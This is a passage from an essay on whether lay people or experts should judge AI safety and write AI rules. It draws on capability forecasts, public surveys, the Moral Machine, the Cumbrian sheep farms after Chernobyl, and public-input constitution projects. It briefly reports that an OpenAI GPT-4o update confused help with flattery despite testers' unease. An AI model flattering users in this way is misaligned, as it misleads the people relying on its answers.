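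According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a researcher at METR, the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. By a rough estimate, if the length of tasks it can complete 80% of the time grew at the same pace from May, it would reach about seven hours by the end of the year. That is close to the length that the median expert expected in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

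This researcher made the same mistake despite being close to the measurements. A month after making forecasts for 2026, the researcher already found those about software engineering much too conservative.

The differences between the groups on the first question are too small to mean much, partly because the measure is imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours at 50% reliability, had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. An interval that wide makes it impossible to tell whether 3 or 3.5 hours was the better forecast. The groups differed far more on the second question, where the public's forecast appears to be the least accurate.

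The public also revised its views least. The institute asked the panel twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 means as important as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. A lay judge with an out-of-date idea of what AI can do might approve an action because they think the system couldn't do damage with it.

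Relying on these measurements can also lead people to overestimate AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research work than METR's figures suggest. He adds that OpenAI's internal figure for 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. A plausible reason, given by Lee, is that test tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas real work depends on other people and its goals may change. If Naam is right, the public's forecasts of slower progress may be less wrong about AI in use than about AI on tests.

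### From capability to safety

None of these forecasts is about whether an action is safe. A person can know that a model can finish a three-hour programming task without knowing which hint will mislead a child, or whether a chatbot should agree with someone who is angry at a colleague.

Capability matters more when the danger comes from what the system itself might do. Knowledge of capability was necessary but not sufficient when specialists tested Anthropic's models for hacking ability. They knew roughly how capable the models were, because they were measuring it, but they still overlooked the open connection.

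Forecasts of capability also affect people's estimates of risk, which makes those estimates hard to compare. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose, for simplicity, that these are the only two possibilities and that someone gives rapid progress a probability *r*. The total risk is then

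0.10*r* + 0.02(1 − *r*).

Someone who thinks rapid progress is 75% likely would put the total risk at 8%, while someone who thinks it is 25% likely would put it at 4%, even if they agree completely about how dangerous each kind of AI would be. If a survey recorded only the total, one of them would seem to take safety less seriously. To compare judgements of safety, researchers need to describe the same system to lay people and experts and ask what harm it would do.

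### What the public and the experts fear

Respondents to the same survey estimated how likely AI is to cause an event by the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's previous survey, the public was more worried than experts about how AI would affect the United States and its people over the next 20 years.

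| Share who expect that | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect will be positive | 57.5% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 48.6% |
| People will get better at making difficult decisions | 58.3% | 36.9% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 66.7% |

The public is thus less hopeful than the experts and also less inclined to expect a disaster. These views are compatible, since someone can think that AI will slowly make people worse at deciding things for themselves, as 39% of the public do, without expecting any single event to kill 50 people. An expert can expect both great benefits and an occasional catastrophe. The question of which group is "more worried" therefore has no single answer, and a judge who looks out for gradual harm might notice different things from one who looks out for accidents.

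Part of the gap over disasters could arise because people underestimate how small yearly chances add up over a quarter of a century. If the chance of a disaster were the same every year, 62% by the end of 2050 would correspond to about 4% a year, and 35% to a little under 2%. This explanation seems possible, given how many MIT students failed to follow a build-up of shoppers in a store, but the survey did not test it. The public's slower expectations of AI progress could also account for the difference.

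It will take until 2050 to find out which group was nearer the truth about disasters, and the questions about relationships and decisions may never have an agreed answer. Rowe and Wright's warning applies here as well. The institute's experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Some of them work in companies that profit from AI, and probably few have jobs that they expect to lose to it. Their greater hopefulness may come from what they know, but it may also come from how AI is likely to treat people like them. (An economist on the panel need not have any training in AI, either, so the comparison is not strictly between AI experts and lay people.)

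AI experts and the public almost agree about relationships. Both are concerned that people will get worse at forming them, whereas only 50.9% of superforecasters expect this. A rating of a single chatbot reply would miss this kind of long-term harm. The agreement between experts and the public doesn't show whether either group could identify which replies would contribute to it.

### Whom a driverless car should spare

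People would still disagree about some choices even if everyone could foresee the outcomes. The Moral Machine, a website about unavoidable driverless-car crashes, presented only choices of this kind. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) summarise its results, from some 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people, in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences in the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*.

Each visitor saw 13 dilemmas. The researchers varied nine factors, such as the age and number of the possible victims, and measured how much each factor changed the chance that visitors would spare someone. For youth the difference was 0.49. If either the young or the old group has to die, and the chance of sparing the young is *q*, then

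*q* − (1 − *q*) = 0.49,

so *q* is about 0.75, and visitors spared the young about three times out of four. They had a slightly stronger preference for saving more lives (0.51) and for saving people over pets (0.58). They also tended to spare people who were crossing legally (0.35) and people of high social status (0.35), and had a weak tendency to spare women over men (0.12).

Germany asked a commission of experts in ethics, technology and law to write guidelines for automated vehicles. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, an article by the Moral Machine's creators in the magazine *Behavioral Scientist*, compares the commission's views with the public's. Both agreed that a car should sacrifice animals to save people. The public largely approved of sparing children at the expense of the elderly, but the commission rejected any discrimination by age.

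Technical knowledge could not show that either side was wrong here. A person who would spare the child may be thinking of the years of life at stake, and the commission may have thought that the state must not value one citizen above another. The experts did not all agree either. The Moral Machine's creators note that the commission recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but also prohibited "offsetting" victims against one another. They read this as an attempt to combine two contradictory opinions.

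If policymakers let public preferences break such a tie, the result depends on which public they consult. Visitors from an "Eastern" group, which includes most Islamic, Confucian and South Asian countries, gave much less weight to youth than visitors from elsewhere. In countries with greater economic inequality, visitors were more inclined to spare people of high status. A company that sold the same car everywhere could not follow all of these preferences, and few people would want a car in any country to favour people of high status.

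### Criticisms of the method

The sharpest criticism of the Moral Machine is that it forced people to discriminate. Visitors had to choose which group the car would kill and could not say that it should ignore the difference between them. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested this in 2020 by adding the option to treat both groups equally. Paulo and colleagues report the results, which depend heavily on the options offered and their wording.

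| Choices offered | Spare the young | Treat young and old equally | Save more lives | Treat larger and smaller groups equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options only | 96.1% | not offered | 99.6% | not offered |
| Equality added, first wording | 22.2% | 77.3% | 60.0% | 39.7% |
| Equality added, second wording | 38.8% | 61.1% | 81.6% | 17.9% |

In the first wording, the equality option was the only one that didn't mention killing, so some people may have thought nobody would die if they chose it. The second wording, which 843 Americans saw, fixed this. Most still preferred to ignore age, and a large majority still wanted to save more lives.

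That is close to what the German commission recommended, so the best-known disagreement between the public and the experts may be due in large part to how the question was designed. This is uncertain because the samples differ in size and nationality, but it would be rash to cite the Moral Machine as proof that lay people want cars to favour the young.

Awad and colleagues replied with previously unpublished data. After the 13 dilemmas, 585,531 visitors could correct a summary of their own preferences by moving sliders, for example between "young" and "old", with the middle available as an equality option. More than 99% moved at least one slider, but the strong preferences, including the one for youth, weakened only somewhat. Initially weak preferences, such as the one for women over men, moved to the middle.

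Paulo and colleagues doubt that this settles the matter. People who have just made 13 decisions may not like to contradict themselves, so they may leave a slider near where they found it. The two tests may also have measured different things. "Treat them equally" could mean that the car should ignore who the people are and stay in its lane, or that it should choose at random. A random choice would kill the larger group about half the time, which hardly anyone says they want. The size of the preference for equality will remain uncertain until someone asks people the question with its meaning spelled out.

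Other critics object that the dilemmas are too artificial, because real crashes offer more than two options and no car can know for certain who will die. Awad and colleagues answer that simple cases are needed to separate one preference from another, just as a controlled experiment holds other things constant. Paulo and colleagues explain that philosophers defend such thought experiments in a related way, by arguing that what matters is how people's answers change between two similar cases. This change can be informative even if neither case would ever occur. Whether the defence works is an open question in ethics generally.

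Another objection is that people do not act as they say they would. Awad and colleagues accept this but consider it irrelevant. They argue that a driver in an emergency acts on reflex, but engineers can program a car in advance, so it is more useful to know what people think is right when they have time to consider it. This seems a good answer for anyone who writes constraints, since that work is also done in advance. But it assumes that people considered their answers, and a visitor who clicks through 13 dilemmas on an entertaining website may not have.

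The creators concede that visitors chose to come to the site and were probably more interested in technology than most people, so the sample does not represent the population of any country. They also would not hand the results to engineers to program into cars. They want lay opinion to inform policymakers without binding them.

Bigman and Gray's experiment is useful to anyone who asks a crowd to write constraints. If people can choose only between "favour the young" and "favour the old", the result will be a rule about age, even if nobody wanted one. Most people might have chosen "ignore age" if it had been an option.

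## Cases in which lay people and specialists shared the work

Surveys put the same questions to lay people and experts separately, but some practical problems, including a much-discussed case involving sheep, need the knowledge of both. The outcome then depends on who decides which part of the problem.

### Hill farmers and government scientists

In May 1986, thunderstorms over the British hills brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and sheep ate it with the grass. The government first said there was no risk. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria, in north-west England, and north Wales. It said the ban would last three weeks, but some restrictions remained for 26 years.

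Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains where the three weeks came from. Officials took action when lamb contained more than 1,000 becquerels of caesium per kilogram (a becquerel is a unit of radioactivity), and samples from Cumbria had reached 1,500. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, so its concentration halves about every 12 days. If they take in no more of it, the level after *t* days is

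1,500 × (1/2)^(*t*/12).

If the lambs took in no more caesium, the level would fall below 1,000 after about a week and reach roughly 450 after three weeks, so the forecast left a margin. But the lambs did take in more. Caesium binds to the lowland clay soils where scientists had studied it, and stays out of new grass. In the acidic, peaty soils of the hills it remains mobile, so the grass took it up again and the lambs went on eating it.

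In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne reports from interviews with Cumbrian farmers that scientists ignored what the farmers knew. The scientists advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass until the caesium fell. Every hill farmer knew that this grass was scarce and that a whole flock would strip it within days. In one experiment, scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on several plots and fenced sheep into each one. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the results. The scientists went ahead, and later abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

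The farmers were right about grazing and fences, which they dealt with every day. But the worst mistake was about soil chemistry, and nothing in Wynne's account suggests that the farmers could have corrected it. Some ecologists later told his team that they had known how long the contamination would last and had warned the government. Wynne calls the question of who knew what extremely complex, but if the ecologists were right, consulting different specialists would have improved the long-term forecast more than consulting lay people.

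Many farmers suspected that the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor fire had released caesium in 1957. Scientists attributed it to Chernobyl because of the ratio between two forms of caesium, which is about two to one in fresh fallout and about ten to one in typical material from Sellafield. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had been right to distrust the scientists' certainty, but this did not fully confirm their theory that Sellafield was the source, which some of them based on where steam from the cooling towers met the hillsides.

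Much of their distrust came from experience with the people making the claims. The authorities had been secretive about the fire, and the scientists had made two confident forecasts that proved wrong and had not admitted a mistake. People can judge claimants in this way without knowing anything about soil or radiation, and they could do the same with an AI company that says its product is safe.

### Experience without certificates

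The Cumbrian case is often cited as evidence that the public has expertise of its own. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) draws a narrower conclusion. On its account, the farmers were experts on hill sheep who lacked formal qualifications, rather than lay people, and their knowledge belonged to a small group with long practice. A randomly chosen Londoner would have known no more than the scientists about how fences affect hill sheep. The paper also holds that not all experience produces expertise.

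Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is enough to talk usefully with people who do that work. Two groups can combine their knowledge as long as one understands the other. The scientists, for example, could have learned enough about hill farming to use the farmers' advice without the farmers having to study radiation. If specialists will not make this effort, lay people may need a go-between or have to learn the specialists' language themselves, as AIDS activists in San Francisco did before researchers let them into discussions about drug trials.

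The same reasoning sometimes favours less public involvement. In December 1984, two American government agencies deliberately crashed a remote-controlled airliner to test a fuel designed to reduce fires. Television viewers saw flames destroy the aircraft almost completely, and newspapers declared the fuel a failure. Specialists noticed that the crash had been more severe than planned because a steel pylon entered an engine, that some passengers could have escaped, and that much of the fuel had not burned. Earlier that year, the British electricity board had crashed a train into a flask for used nuclear fuel, and the flask survived. The board's chairman told viewers that if this did not convince them, nothing would. Other experts objected that the board had removed the rails beyond the point of impact, and that those rails might have pierced the flask.

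In both tests the public saw what happened but could not tell what it meant. Hindsight feedback on AI systems faces the same difficulty. It works well when the consequence is a television without 8K resolution, but it may work badly when the consequence is a pupil's test result or a patient's recovery, which someone has to interpret before using it to judge the action.

Collins and Evans's argument implies that a teacher should count as an expert on what a hint does to pupils, whether or not the teacher knows about AI, and that the makers of a tutoring program should learn enough about teaching to understand a teacher's objections. The argument also limits the standing of AI experts. Collins and Evans argue that scientists outside their own speciality are usually no better placed to judge than the general public, which presumably applies to an image-recognition researcher asked whether a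 chatbot will harm lonely people. Crowd workers qualify as judges only where the relevant experience is common. That may still include many questions, because Collins and Evans treat users' experience as part of the relevant expertise for technologies the public uses itself, such as cars and personal computers, and chatbots seem to be another.

Having a right to be heard is different from having relevant knowledge. Collins and Evans imagine that a group of London financiers buys the Cumbrian farms just before the accident and employs the farmers as managers. Many of the stakeholder rights pass to the financiers, but all the knowledge stays with the farmers. A survey can record what stakeholders want and a solicitor can speak for them, but only the people who have a skill can use it.

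Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, replies that the public and experts often disagree about what the issue is, and that how much expertise each side has is secondary. Officials who treat a new technology purely as a question of risk will take every objection for a misunderstanding of the risk. He also doubts that anyone can separate the scientific part of a decision from the political part as neatly as Collins and Evans propose, because each shapes the other and officials then present the result as science.

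The first of these criticisms applies to constraint specification. A parent who thinks that a program should not be teaching eight-year-olds at all cannot say so by answering "yes" or "no" to a hint. Mandel and colleagues assume that somebody has already decided whether the program should be teaching them.

### Principles that the public voted on

Public processes for writing AI rules mostly serve people's right to be heard. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project. The process builds on Constitutional AI, a method of training a language model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic's staff had compiled the company's existing constitution, but members of the public supplied the principles for this experiment.

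The 1,002 participants were a sample of American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

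The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They reworded some of these, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users", for example. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

The researchers chose among the remaining statements with software that divided the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion and scored each statement. The score was the share of the first group that agreed multiplied by the share of the second group that agreed. The researchers took statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. The following invented examples show how this scoring works when one group is twice as large as the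 other.

| Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Agreement overall | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 90% | 80% | 87% | 0.72 | No, narrowly |
| 99% | 60% | 86% | 0.59 | No |

All three statements have about the same support overall, but the score penalises a statement that one group likes much less than the other does. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, welcomes the process as a step towards more democratic AI but notes that it is still a kind of majority rule. The score protects the smaller of the two groups but gives little protection to a minority spread across both. If a principle would hurt 5% of people in each group and everyone else supports it, it scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and is easily included.

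Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked about contentious topics, it tended to reframe them in positive terms instead of refusing to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

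These are real effects on a trained model, which few public consultations about AI can show. But the participants only said how they wanted an AI to behave. Nobody asked them to predict what would happen if millions of people used such a model for years. The researchers supplied sample statements to start the voting, including "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". That statement is easy to agree with, but it doesn't explain how to tell help from flattery, which is where OpenAI's GPT-4o update went wrong.

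### Rankings that OpenAI turned into proposals

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reports recruiting about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking. Participants were not asked to read the Model Spec, the long document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI's researchers had selected prompts on which people could reasonably disagree, and the company accepts that this selection shaped the feedback. Mandel and colleagues used randomly chosen real situations in their own work because a designer who picks the cases can bias the answers.

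A language model then ranked the same replies based on its interpretation of the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is rough because the Model Spec leaves room for interpretation and the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the document.

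OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in them, drafted changes, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the rankings and explanations and drafted the changes, and a model checked whether the explanations supported them. The researcher worked more slowly but noticed more. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the reply to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this.

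OpenAI staff made the final decisions. They accepted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. They considered dangers that nobody could see in a single reply, such as large-scale political manipulation under a more permissive rule. The participants had judged each reply in isolation, so they might have approved of erotica, for example, without thinking about children's safety or users who become emotionally dependent. OpenAI also said that it was less likely to accept changes to the Model Spec's highest-ranking instructions.

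OpenAI therefore kept the long-term and society-wide judgements for its own staff. The study does not show how well lay people would have made these judgements, or whether the staff made them well. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it reports no measurements of a model trained on the changed document. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says that it is investing in public feedback of this kind.

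### Dividing goals from predictions

Someone who ranks chatbot replies may be expressing a wish, a forecast, or both. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who is rating replies to a user in a medical emergency. She wants the user to survive and chooses the reply she thinks will help most. If she is wrong about the medicine, her rating won't reflect what she wants. She may also appear to disagree with her neighbour about values when they only expect different results.

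Their remedy is to ask the public for objectives and have specialists write the rules. They tried it on three kinds of conversation about mental health, from general information to high-risk cases:

1. About 300 members of the American public discussed what a chatbot should achieve, and a language model condensed their statements into draft objectives.
2. Seven mental-health specialists revised the drafts in a two-hour workshop.
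3. About 300 members of the public voted on the revised objectives. The final sets had 96% to 98% support.
4. The specialists produced between nine and 27 rules for each kind of conversation and judged whether each rule would help or hinder each objective.

An earlier process that asked the public about a policy on the same subject reached 76% support. Konya and colleagues suspect their figure is higher because people no longer had to agree on predictions. This is plausible, but objectives are also easier to support because people can agree to them before making the awkward choices.

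The specialists were less united. Each rule's score for an objective was the share of specialists who expected the rule to help minus the share who expected it to do harm. The average score was 0.35, which could mean, for example, that 45% expected a benefit, 10% harm and 45% no difference. Konya and colleagues regard all the rules as reasonably well matched to their objectives, but the specialists were not sure that every rule would work.

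A language model then used the rules to rate 65 chatbot replies, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of mental-health specialists. This shows that written rules can reproduce specialists' opinions quite well. It is sensible to have specialists predict which replies will help users, but nobody followed any users to check those predictions, so the result does not show that the specialists were right.

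Others divide the work according to how much people disagree about values. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) ask how policymakers should use the results of the Moral Machine. They argue that public preference alone should not decide how self-driving cars behave. For instance, they hold that a wish to save members of one's own ethnic group should not influence policy, however many people share it.

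They also reject leaving the matter to moral philosophers, who disagree among themselves. Suppose a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Utilitarians would divert it, some philosophers who believe in strict duties would not, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin to give all six people the same chance of survival. Philosophers' intuitions also change with the wording of a case, as other people's do.

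Under CREP, public attitudes are one input to a deliberation aimed at coherence between those attitudes, people's behaviour and ethical principles. They count for much more where reasonable people disagree than where there is an ethical consensus. Whoever runs the deliberation therefore has considerable power, because they decide which disagreements are reasonable. If the German commission on automated vehicles had run it, the commission might have rejected a public preference for sparing the young as discrimination.

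Mandel and colleagues propose a simpler division, in which crowd workers handle clear cases and real stakeholders take part in contested ones, such as when to reopen an economy in a pandemic. Someone still has to recognise the contested cases. Disagreement within the crowd is an obvious sign, but a crowd can also agree because none of its members belongs to the group that would suffer. Parents of disabled children, for example, might object to a hint that a thousand other people had all approved.

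### Who chose the safety limit

The later history of the Cumbrian sheep is a good test of whether goals and predictions can be separated. Almost everyone would have supported the goal that lamb should be safe to eat. For more than 20 years, officials treated lamb as unsafe if it contained over 1,000 becquerels of caesium per kilogram. That limit looks like a scientific finding, and under the method of Konya and colleagues, specialists would have set it.

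In 2010 and 2011, the Food Standards Agency, which had taken over responsibility for food safety, instead estimated how much radiation a person would receive in a year from eating the lamb, which depends on how much they eat as well as how contaminated the meat is. Even for people with fairly high exposure, the estimates were at most 0.21 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose), compared with an international reference level of 1. The agency lifted all the restrictions in June 2012. Nisbet writes that the old limit was right just after the accident, but that officials then kept it for years without questioning it.

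Both measures served the same objective, but one kept farms under restriction and the other released them. Scientists could measure the caesium and estimate the dose, but their training did not settle whether to protect the average consumer or the person who eats the most lamb, how much extra risk is acceptable, or whether to count the disruption to farmers' lives, as the new approach did. These choices were part of the technical rule, so a public that had voted only on the objective would not have seen them.

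Farmers had become more involved in these decisions over the years. They helped take the measurements on their own sheep and discussed the results with the monitoring teams. They came to trust local scientists who were open about what they did not know, but never central government. When radiation specialists proposed alternatives to the monitoring in 1997, such as giving sheep a substance that reduces the uptake of caesium, farmers and other groups rejected many of them, partly because treatment might spoil the lamb's reputation as a natural product. In 2012 a few Welsh farmers still worried that lifting the restrictions might lead shoppers to misunderstand the risk and stop buying. The farmers knew their market well, but this fear seems to have been mistaken, as the agency received no complaints from consumers.

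A rule for a tutoring program could hide the same kind of choice. Specialists might allow any hint that fewer than 2% of pupils misunderstand, and the public might never learn that most of those pupils are still learning English. Konya and colleagues had the public vote on the specialists' version of the objectives, but not on the rules. A vote on the rules, with examples of who gains and who loses under each, would let people object to value choices they could not have anticipated. It would take more time, and some objections would no doubt rest on wrong predictions.

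### The competence that European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for human oversight of AI systems in use. The strictest of these rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used to select job applicants, judge creditworthiness or assess pupils. Once these provisions take effect, Article 26 will require organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need.

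Article 14 requires makers to design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and remain aware that people tend to rely too heavily on a machine's answers. Systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, are subject to a unanimity rule like the one in the crowd experiments. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for some police and border work.

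The text adopted in 2024 describes competence as the ability to supervise a particular system in a particular job. It does not require a degree in AI or set an examination. A teacher with suitable training could have this competence when an AI researcher who had never seen the system might not. The preamble mentions "AI literacy", which the Act defines as enough skill and understanding to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. That is closer to what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise in AI than to contributory expertise.

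Authority is a separate requirement. The unease of OpenAI's expert testers, for example, did not stop the GPT-4o update.

Article 14 describes an overseer who watches a system at work and steps in when something goes wrong. Such a person can notice when the system wrongly rejects a job applicant or marks an essay badly. The article does not require overseers to predict how a year of individually acceptable outputs will affect a pupil.
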